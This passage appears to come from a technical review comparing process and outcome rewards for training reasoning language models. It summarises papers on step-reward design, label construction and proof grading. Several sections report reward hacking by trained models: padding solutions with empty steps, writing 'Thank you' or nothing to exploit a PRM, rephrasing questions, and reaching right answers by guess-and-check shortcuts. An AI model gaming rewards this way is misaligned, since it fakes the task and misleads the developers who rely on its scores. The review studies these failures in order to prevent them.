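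One of their constructions shows how the growth can be proportional. In it, the rule contains a secret string of bits and writes the next bit whenever the text so far matches the start of the string. Suppose the secret string begins with 100 zeros and $T$ is 100. If the prompt is a single zero, the answer is bit 101. If the prompt is two zeros, the answer is bit 102, and so on. A learner that sees only answers needs 100 different prompts to learn bits 101 to 200. A single chain that starts from 100 zeros contains all of them.

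The theorem requires a finite set of tokens, a family of rules simple enough to learn and a single correct answer to each prompt. Hanneke and colleagues point out that mathematical proofs don't meet the last condition, because a statement can have many valid proofs. The restriction on the family of rules matters too. In their example without it, no training is needed when $T$ is even, but full chains are not enough when $T$ is odd.

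These results on worked solutions apply most directly to imitation. Step rewards usually come from labels on the model's own attempts, and these labels contain less information than worked solutions. A label that marks line 12 as wrong does not show what line 12 should have been, so the savings for step rewards could be much smaller.

### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

Outcome labels may also teach a model to check steps. Fan and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with a model that judges solutions instead of writing them. The judge reads a problem and a solution, writes an analysis, labels each step valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but the update reinforces the whole response, including the analysis. If checking steps carefully leads to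 more correct verdicts, training should make careful checking more common.

The team trained two four-billion-parameter models on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. On ProcessBench, one model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The other, which already wrote long chains of thought, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. It outscored Zhang and colleagues' much larger PRM, which was trained on step labels and scored 78.3.

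Most of the improvement depended on the written analysis. Training raised the first model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote an analysis, but by only 0.7 points when it gave only labels. Two people with PhD-level training examined the trained model's work on 60 solutions. The model had correctly located the first error in 47 and correctly explained it in 38 of those 47.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality about information, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let $S$ be the information that the written analysis adds about which steps are valid. Then

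$$S \ge U_{\text{before}} - h(p) - U_{\text{steps}}.$$

Here $U_{\text{before}}$ is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it writes the analysis. The second term depends on the share $p$ of wrong verdicts. The function $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty in an event with probability $p$. The last term, $U_{\text{steps}}$, is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the judge were given the correct validity label for every step.

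Suppose the judge starts with no information about the outcome, so $U_{\text{before}}$ is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, $h(p)$ is 0.47 bits. If the steps almost determine the outcome, $U_{\text{steps}}$ might be 0.1 bits. For the judge to be this accurate, the analysis must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps.

The inequality also shows when outcome training may fail to teach step checking:

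- **The outcome is easy to predict.** If the judge can guess the outcome from the problem and solution without analysis, $U_{\text{before}}$ is small. At 0.47 bits, the bound in the example drops below zero and guarantees nothing.
- **The verdicts stay inaccurate.** If training does not reduce $p$, then $h(p)$ remains large.
- **The steps are loosely tied to the outcome.** An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even though every step it did take was valid. $U_{\text{steps}}$ is then large. On a test with agents that use tools, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average.

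A weak starting model is another risk, even when the information is available. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging whether solutions were correct, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned a shortcut for predicting that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

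The inequality concerns only the information in the analysis, so a judge could write an informative analysis and still label some steps wrongly. The result also concerns judging, and training a model to solve problems may not have the same effect. When Fan and colleagues used an outcome reward to train the first model to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Feng and colleagues had seen this score rise during such training, but they started from a base model, which may have had more to learn about checking. Getting better at finding errors also did little to help the judge choose among solutions. The judge that scored 85.2 picked a right answer from eight solutions 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training.

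### Which conditions hold in real training

The value of step information depends on the task and the learner in all of these results, but the results predict a gain under different conditions.

| Result | When step information should help most | Assumption that language-model training can break |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | When solutions are long, though at most by a polynomial factor if coverage is good | Different attempts pass through the same states |
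| Chen and colleagues | When totals hide a pattern that single rewards reveal | The learner sees the true step rewards, apart from random noise |
| Altabaa and colleagues | When bad methods often get the answer right but write different chains | The learner can reproduce the chains |
| Hanneke and colleagues | When chains are long and each answer reveals little of the rule | Every prompt has one correct answer |
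| Fan and colleagues | When the outcome is easy to guess or loosely tied to the steps | The judge can express real checking in words |

In practice, the most serious problem for step rewards is the assumption that they are accurate. As *VeriGate* notes, a PRM's scores can be biased or badly calibrated. Random noise averages out as the data grow, but a consistent bias does not. In the game of hot and cold, if the first reward is too high for one wrong direction, more episodes only make the learner more confident in that direction, and the exponential advantage of step rewards disappears. A learner with accurate totals would still find the right direction eventually, so an informative PRM can do worse than a plain answer check.

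None of these theorems includes the price of a label. A solution with all its steps and a bare answer each counts as one example in them, though a program can often check answers almost for free. In the calculation with a million hypotheses, 84 worked solutions replaced about 1,690 answers, so worked solutions save money only if each costs less than about 20 times as much as an answer.

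## Which kind of step reward helps: correctness, progress or first error

A developer who rewards steps has to decide what each step's score measures and how training combines the scores. The term "process reward" covers several such choices, which can lead to different rewards for the same solution.

Suppose a model writes four sound steps, and a PRM that judges soundness scores each at 0.9. The model then adds ten empty steps, which score 0.95 each because they contain no error. The model's chance of finishing correctly is 0.3 after the first step, 0.5 after the second and third, and 0.8 after the fourth, and it stays at 0.8 through the empty steps.

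| Reward | Four sound steps | With ten empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of soundness scores | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| Lowest soundness score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of chances of success | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Sum of progress since the first step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The progress rewards for the second, third and fourth steps are 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and each empty step gets 0. Both rewards that increase with padding are sums of scores that stay high on empty steps.

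### Labels from sampled completions

Many PRMs learn from labels that no person wrote. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a second model, the completer, finish the solution $N = 8$ times from that step. If $a_j$ is the answer from completion $j$ and $a^*$ is the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

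$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of completions with } a_j = a^*}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If three of the eight completions are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still lists soft and hard labels as the two common ways to label steps by sampling.

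Both labels measure how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer, so the invalid step of striking out the 6s in 16/64 would get a perfect label because it gives the correct result, 1/4. A sound step in a hard problem can get a label of 0 if the model completing the solution is too weak to finish from there.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of the second problem when they labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by completions and by asking a language model to judge each step. On GSM8K, where completions usually succeed, the PRM trained on completions was better at finding errors, scoring 74.0 against 60.9 for the PRM trained on judgments. On a set of olympiad problems it was worse, scoring 19.4 against 39.4. It accepted only 41% of the fully correct olympiad solutions, while the other PRM accepted 97%.

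The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* warns that a step's correctness may be unrelated to its value, which is the chance of success from that point. It cites DuaShepherd, a reward model that predicts both separately and does better than one that predicts value alone.

Developers also use completions to look for the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a method called OmegaPRM does this with a binary search. In a wrong solution with 16 steps, it starts from step 8. If some completions from there reach the correct answer, it searches the later half, and otherwise the earlier half, so it needs about four rounds of completions instead of 16. The search finds the point after which completions no longer reach the correct answer, which may come later than the first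 false step if the model writing them can correct the mistake.

Sampled labels can still help in training, even though they are flawed measures of soundness. In *Math-Shepherd*, Mistral-7B reached 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH when trained with the paper's PRM, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% when trained with an ORM. The comparison did not include the strongest outcome reward, an exact check of the answer.

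### Progress, measured by another model

Rewards based on sampled labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over ORMs. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding the change in the chance of success instead of the chance itself. Their argument is easiest to see in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few. Suppose a new step lowers one solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises a second solution's from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by the chance of success favors the first solution, even though its latest step made it less likely to succeed. Giving some weight to progress can keep the second solution in the search.

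It may seem natural to measure progress by the chances of the model in training. In reinforcement learning, however, this adds nothing. A policy-gradient update already compares the expected result after a step with the model's average result from the same point, so adding the model's own progress makes the update larger without changing its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. Their reward for step $t$ is

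$$V_t + \alpha\left(V_t^{\text{prover}} - V_{t-1}^{\text{prover}}\right),$$

where $V_t$ is the chance that the model in training finishes correctly after the step, $V_t^{\text{prover}}$ is the chance that the prover does, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any point, even after a useless step, so its chance of success barely changes from step to step. A very weak prover's chance also barely changes, because it fails from almost any point. A simple way to adjust the prover's strength is to give it $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose $p$ is 0.2 after a good step and 0.1 after a poor one.

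| Attempts $K$ | After the good step | After the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues proved a more general version under idealized conditions. The guaranteed improvement from an update is larger when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the model's possible next steps, and smaller when the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts with the model's own chances of success after each one.

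The experiments tested Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. In beam search with the smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32 attempts. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was for itself.

Beam search with progress rewards was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model (ORM) to choose among finished solutions. Part of this gain came from searching step by step. The new reward model beat the ORM by about 4% when it was used only to rank finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model. Rewarding progress also helped within beam search, making it about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search guided only by the chance of success.

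In reinforcement learning, the two smaller models did more than 7% better with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as much training. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, even though both models soon outperformed it.

The progress reward also seems to have preserved variety in the model's approaches. After outcome training, the smallest model was less likely than before to find a right answer when given 64 or more attempts. Critics of outcome rewards have reported the same loss of solvable problems elsewhere. The model trained with progress rewards did not show this decline. It could be rewarded for a promising start even if it later went wrong, so training was less likely to narrow it to the few approaches that had already worked.

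Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need "simpler, repetitive, and even incorrect steps" on the way to an answer, so they did not intend their reward to promote soundness.

### Why progress is safer than value

Jia and colleagues proved that, with accurate estimates, rewarding progress doesn't change which policy is best, whatever prover measures it. The reason is that progress rewards cancel when added. If $R$ is the final result, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then a solution with $T$ steps earns

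$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_t^{\text{prover}} - V_{t-1}^{\text{prover}}\right) = R - V_0^{\text{prover}}.$$

The prover's chance of success before the first step, $V_0^{\text{prover}}$, is the same for every solution to the problem, so subtracting it can't make a wrong solution a better choice than a right one.

Rewards for the chance of success have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues show this with a task in which the first step leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second step earns 1 or 0 from b, and 2/3 or 1/2 from c. The best plan earns 1 by going to b. But if the prover always takes the worse second step, it earns 0 from b and 1/2 from c, so its value estimates favor c.

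| Plan | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then the better step | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c, then the better step | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |

A model that maximizes the sum of values goes to c and loses a third of the possible reward. The sum counts the expected reward at c and then the reward itself, so it partly counts the same reward twice. Language models can exploit this double counting. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, the trained models only rephrased the question. The prover could solve the problem from any rephrasing, so each one received a high reward, whereas a progress reward would have been almost zero.

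The theorem has limits as a safety guarantee. It allows for small errors in the progress estimates, but the possible loss grows with the length of the task and with how poorly the data cover the steps a model might take. Training can push a model toward the steps where the estimates are worst. The guarantee also applies to the total reward, but Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If they also credited it with all later progress, the sum would be the final result minus a number fixed before the step, and the choice of prover would make no difference on average. Their method gives up some of the theorem's protection to make the prover useful.

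### Letting the worst step decide

Clip and Delta, the two remedies proposed by Gao and colleagues, discourage padding by changing the score of each step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep soundness scores and change how training turns them into credit. Their method, PURE, judges a solution by its lowest-scoring step, as many teams do when they use a PRM for selection. If step $w$ of $n$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

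$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, where a negative score marks an error. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, which gives 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. Even the wrong step gets positive credit, because a good score follows it. PURE gives −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0, so the wrong step no longer gets positive credit, but the two sound steps before it get the same penalty as the error.

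The team trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. In one version, training also included an answer check for a random tenth of the problems. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
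| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM alone roughly matched training with the answer check, and it reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% as many updates. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80 the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen to around 30, well below its starting point, so whether the PRM helped or hurt depended on how its scores were combined.

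The combined reward's 5-point advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one contest set, on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The other two models gained less, but their gains came from several tests.

PURE also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around update 270 of the PRM-only run, the PRM's reward rose while correctness fell sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for such a step can't reflect that no solution follows. The accuracies in the table come from each run's best saved version, so they don't show this collapse.

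Checking some answers kept the combined run stable, but this protection failed when the team doubled the weight of the process reward. The model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Neither the answer check nor the PRM penalized these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Rewarding the part before the first error

Wrong solutions often begin with correct steps, and PURE gives no credit for them. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening, or "good prefix", made up 34% of the steps.

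The team also tested whether these good prefixes were useful. They had a model attempt each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times, then sampled 32 continuations from the good prefix of each wrong attempt. Eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts now had at least one correct continuation. Some of this may be luck, since each of those eight problems got 1,024 more attempts (32 continuations from each of 32 prefixes).

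Training uses the PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution, taken as the first step that scores below 0.8. Every word of a correct solution gets a value of 1. In a wrong solution, the words in the rewarded prefix get 0.5 and the rest get 0. A word's advantage is its value minus a baseline, which is calculated by averaging the word values within each attempt at the problem and then averaging the results across all attempts.

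Suppose a model makes two wrong attempts at a problem, and in each the first 40% earns a reward of 0.5 and the rest earns 0. Each attempt averages 0.2, so the rewarded prefixes get an advantage of +0.3 and the rest gets −0.2. An outcome reward would provide no learning signal here because both attempts are wrong. If one attempt is right instead, the average across the two is 0.6. The right solution gets +0.4, the prefix of the wrong one gets −0.1 and the remainder gets −0.6. The prefix still loses some probability, though much less than the part that went wrong. For an instruction-tuned model, this loss was prevented by raising any negative advantage in the prefix to zero.

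Rewarding the whole prefix led to another form of padding. The program identified steps by labels such as "Step 1", and the model learned to split its reasoning into more and more steps, which moved material from a wrong step into correct ones before it. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that this cut-off works in practice but has no principled basis.

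With the shortened prefix, the method beat training on answers alone for all three models. The figures are averages over eight tests.

| Model | Answer check only | Answer check + average PRM score | Answer check + prefix reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Adding the average PRM score to the reward made all three models perform worse than rewarding answers alone, while using a PRM only to locate errors made them perform better. A likely reason is that finding the first error only requires the PRM to score each step on the correct side of a threshold, whereas with averaging, every small difference in score changes the reward.

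### Making the reward depend on the answer

Another way to limit a step reward is to give it only when the final answer is right, as *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Its models answer questions that lead through eight linked Wikipedia articles, hidden among other documents in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. Checking only the final answer would miss cases where a model follows the wrong link but happens to reach the right answer.

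The process reward is the share of the people, places and other entities along the correct route that the response mentions, divided by the highest share in any attempt at the same question. Call this $q$. The total reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.7 + 0.3\,q & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A right answer that mentions half as many of these entities as the best attempt earns 0.85. Without the condition, a wrong answer that listed all of them would earn 0.3, so a model could earn reward by copying names from the documents.

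A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0 accuracy on five tests when trained with the condition and 57.1 without it. The same model scored 53.7 when trained on answers alone and 53.3 before training. Most of the gain thus came from the process reward, and the condition added about two points. Without the condition, the model mentioned fewer of the right entities and gave fewer right answers, but its total reward was higher because wrong answers also earned credit. The other two models gained less from the full method over training on answers alone, scoring 43.8 against 42.9 and 63.7 against 62.3.

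*VeriGate* applies the opposite condition and uses the PRM only when every attempt at a problem is wrong. This is common on hard problems. On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of outcome training. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the method uses the outcome reward alone.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six tests was 27.8 with this method, compared with 24.8 for standard outcome training. It was 21.7 without the condition, when the PRM supplied all the rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 43.6 with the method and 42.0 with outcome training. The paper's abstract reports improvements of about 20% and 12%. These figures average the relative gains on each test, so they mostly reflect large relative gains on tests with low scores. Dr. GRPO,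 a modified outcome-only algorithm, reached 26.6 with the smaller model, so the PRM's advantage over the best outcome baseline was only 1.2 points.

The condition limits padding but doesn't remove the incentive to pad. When all attempts fail, *VeriGate* credits each step with the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones, then compares these sums across the attempts. In the example at the start of this section, the first step would get 13.1 with padding and 3.6 without it, so the comparison would still favor the padded version.

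### Which signals reward soundness

The table shows how each signal treats the solution that strikes out the 6s in 16/64, which gets the right answer by a false step. It assumes that the PRM recognizes the false step and that the scores are otherwise accurate.

| Signal | Right answer by a false step | Sound opening, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of soundness scores | The false step scores low, but other steps can make up for it | Rewarded |
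| Lowest soundness score (PURE) | Penalized | Penalized along with the error |
| Chance of success, from completions | Rewarded | Rewarded if completions succeed |
| Progress under a prover | Rewarded if the false step raises the prover's chance | Rewarded if it raises the prover's chance |
| First error in wrong solutions (*Save the Good Prefix*) | Fully rewarded | Rewarded |
| PRM when all attempts fail (*VeriGate*) | Fully rewarded if another attempt fails | Can be rewarded if all attempts fail |
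| Required entities, if the answer is right (*LongTraceRL*) | Reduced if it omits required entities | No reward |

Only PURE's signal consistently favors sound reasoning over a false step that happens to reach the right answer, and this advantage disappears when training adds an answer check that rewards the flawed solution too. *Save the Good Prefix* and *VeriGate* use judgments of soundness to help a model learn from failures, but neither uses them to question the reasoning behind a right answer. *LongTraceRL* distinguishes between right answers, but only by which entities each response mentions. A response could name them all and still connect them by false reasoning.

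There is therefore much less evidence that these methods make reasoning sounder than that they raise accuracy. *VeriGate* provides some, using a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, to score the trained model's solutions. These averaged 0.14, compared with 0.03 for solutions from a model trained directly on the first PRM's combined scores. But Math-Shepherd learned from sampled completions, so its higher scores indicate a better chance of reaching a correct answer. In addition, fewer than 2% of either model's answers in that test were correct.

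## Tasks where wrong reasoning can reach an accepted answer

Sound reasoning and right answers were fairly closely linked in Uesato and colleagues' grade-school math problems. The link is weaker when a model can guess an answer and check it, and proofs often have no final answer to check. These tasks are harder to study because step checkers are unreliable, so some researchers use artificial problems in which a program can check every step.

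### Word problems with a known structure

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities calculated from earlier ones, so the program that generates it also determines which steps the solution needs. The models trained first on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations and then, in reinforcement learning, on problems with 11 to 14. The hardest test problems had 15 to 20.

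A step counts as correct if it calculates the right quantity from the right earlier quantities and gets the right value. The process reward $R_{\text{pv}}$ is the share of required steps that are correct. Extra steps don't affect it, so padding earns nothing. The outcome reward $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the total is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{pv}}.$$

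The team tried several weights and also a strict version of the reward, which is 1 only if the answer and every required step are correct. For a problem with ten required steps, the rewards would be as follows.

| Solution | Answer only | 0.2 outcome + 0.8 process | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, ten correct steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, seven correct steps | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, nine correct steps | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

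Adding process rewards raised pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The 0.2/0.8 mixture gave the best balance between correct answers and consistent reasoning, and the strict version also improved results substantially.

However, pass@1 in this study counts a solution as correct only if the answer and every required step are correct. The process reward trains the model for exactly what the test measures, while the outcome reward trains it for only part of that. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from better reasoning behind answers that were already right. The result is good evidence that accurate step rewards make reasoning sounder, even on problems longer than those in training, but weaker evidence that they produce more right answers.

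The program determines exactly whether a solution matches the reference, so it can also reject sound reasoning that doesn't match. In one problem, a city has three high schools, the same number of elementary schools and two medical schools. A model could correctly find the total by doubling three and adding two, but this step would fail under the study's rule because it doesn't use the number of elementary schools.

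Counting only verified solutions prevents lucky guesses from inflating pass@K, which is useful in the debate about whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions. On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved the success rate of single attempts but not the rate of success within 128 attempts (pass@128). On longer problems it improved both, raising pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that earlier studies disagreed partly because they tested problems of different difficulty relative to the model's ability.

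### Inferring a missing event

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, used a similar method for logical reasoning. They gave their 107-million-parameter model stories about people who sell, lend, break and repair objects, mixed with facts about who is related to whom. Some questions required deduction, which here means following the events forward to work out, for example, who ends up with an object. Others required abduction, or inferring an unstated cause from its effects. For the rest, the model had to infer a rule about family relationships or complete an analogy.

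In one abduction problem, Charity breaks her ivory chess piece, and later Esther repairs it and gives it away. The piece must have changed hands in between. Esther had owned an ebony cane, which Charity later repairs, so the missing event is a swap. To solve this properly, the model has to work backward through the events, write down who owned the piece before and after each one, and find the unexplained change. But it could also guess the swap, because the story contains only a few kinds of event.

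The reward depended on both the answer and the reasoning. If $P$ is 1 when the whole chain of reasoning matches the reference and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda P + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The team tried six values of $\lambda$, the process share of the reward, from 0 to 1 with two different selections of training problems. For both selections, rewarding only the answer ($\lambda = 0$) left the model's abduction score lower than before reinforcement learning. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 was enough to restore the score. Deduction improved most with $\lambda = 0.8$.

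This study scaled rewards the way DeepSeek's recipe does, which may explain why such a small share was enough. Suppose all six attempts at a problem reach the right answer, but only three have correct reasoning. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the rewards are 1 for those three and 0.8 for the others. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the rewards are 1 and 0.2, but the advantages are again +1 and −1. With $\lambda = 0$, all six rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing about which reasoning was correct.

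The score in this study also requires both correct steps and a correct answer, and one missing or extra step in a deduction or abduction makes the whole solution fail. A model trained only on answers might still have found the missing events but stopped writing out the full chain of ownership. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can damage reasoning a model has already learned, but not that they lower final-answer accuracy. It also used only one training run per setting, and Zhu and colleagues warn against relying on gaps of a few points.

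Process rewards did not make abduction reliable either. In the team's main experiments, which used a process share of 0.8, abduction still often got worse on kinds of stories left out of reinforcement learning. In one run that left out the simplest stories, the model's success rate on them within 128 attempts fell by 18 points.

### Mixed rewards scored by final answers

In their small-model experiment, Palandye and colleagues measured accuracy by final answers alone, so the main score did not favor process rewards. They trained the model with each of the two pure rewards and with three mixtures of them. For 45 of the test questions, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether the reasoning was logically well formed.

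| Share of process reward | Right answers | Well-formed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |

The highest accuracy and the best reasoning came from different rewards. Replacing a tenth of the process reward with an outcome reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the number of well-formed solutions from 10 to 27 out of 45.

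A process share of 0.1 gave lower accuracy than no process reward, whereas a share of 0.2 helped in the abduction experiment. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted. Their mixtures also rewarded matching steps in solutions with wrong answers, which the abduction reward never did. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 4.5-point loss could be due to chance.

### Right answers by guess and check

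Harder problems increase the incentive to guess. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for what they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer but replaces the essential step with a shortcut that doesn't properly justify the answer. One model had to identify a thallium salt in which the metal makes up 81% of the mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage fitted, and stopped without calculating the percentages that would have ruled out thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). Another model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, but recalled that it was a parabola instead of deriving it.

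Testing candidates is not always a shortcut in this sense. A chemist who derives an equation from the data and then uses it to rule out all but one candidate has solved the problem properly. The audit therefore considers both which method the model used and what role it played in the solution.

Ren and colleagues' category of hacks therefore includes some sound reasoning. In the paper's main mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until their product matched. The paper counts this as a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves that the answer is right, and a checker of soundness should accept the solution.

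The team asked experts with PhDs to label 300 solutions, and used the labels to develop a detector in which up to three language models vote. No model voted on its own solutions. The detector's labels matched the experts' labels on 75% of the solutions. It found 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions.

The detector flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers in the two harder groups, the share with a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models. The true rates may be higher. When the team corrected an earlier detector's results using the expert labels, its estimates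 for the three strongest models rose from 31% to 37% in mathematics and from 13% to 22% in physics.

The audit's figures also allow a rough test of the condition in Wen and colleagues' theorem, that sound reasoning must succeed more often than flawed reasoning for outcome training to favor it. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42.0% of the problems correctly, 33.1% without a shortcut and 8.9% with one. It took shortcuts in 20.9% of its solutions, so the success rates were

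$$\frac{8.9}{20.9} \approx 43\% \text{ with a shortcut}, \qquad \frac{33.1}{79.1} \approx 42\% \text{ without one}.$$

If these rates held within each training problem, an outcome reward would do almost nothing to discourage shortcuts. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 7% and 14%, so the reward would still favor solutions without shortcuts. The comparison is approximate because models may use shortcuts on different problems from the ones they solve properly, and some shortcuts are sound.

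The frequency of shortcuts also seems to depend on the form of the answer. The detector flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where many answers are easy to search for, but only 16% on PHYBench, a difficult physics test whose answers are formulas. Ren and colleagues describe this pattern as suggestive and do not claim to have established a cause. If the pattern holds, outcome rewards involve a trade-off, because short answers that a program can easily check are also the easiest for a model to guess and verify.

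The team then told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem they couldn't solve rigorously. One version of the instructions stated the grading rule and permitted enumeration where it was a proper method. The strictest version told the models to plan their derivation in advance and mark which steps they had guessed.

| Instruction | Right answers | Right without a shortcut | Declined |
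|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Stated grading rule | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Planned derivation | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Requiring better reasoning lowered the usual accuracy score in both cases. With the milder instruction, almost all of the loss came from answers that had relied on shortcuts. With the strictest one, the models also lost some properly derived answers. On competition mathematics, where the problems were easier for the models, another instruction raised the share of right answers without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%. These results come from prompting alone. A training reward could also teach a model to derive answers it had previously guessed, which an instruction can't do if the model lacks the ability.

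An ordinary step checker would be a crude way to supply that reward. When the team tested one on solutions with right answers, it flagged 85% of those that used shortcuts but also 53% of those that didn't, often for small slips. Some shortcuts also contain no false step. For example, every step of a numerical search can be correct even if the problem asks for a derivation, so a reward for soundness would not discourage it.

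### Grading proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

Final answers are even less useful for proofs. When the task is to prove a statement, the question already gives the conclusion, and the model has to supply the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained one model to judge proofs and used its judgments to reward a second model that wrote them.

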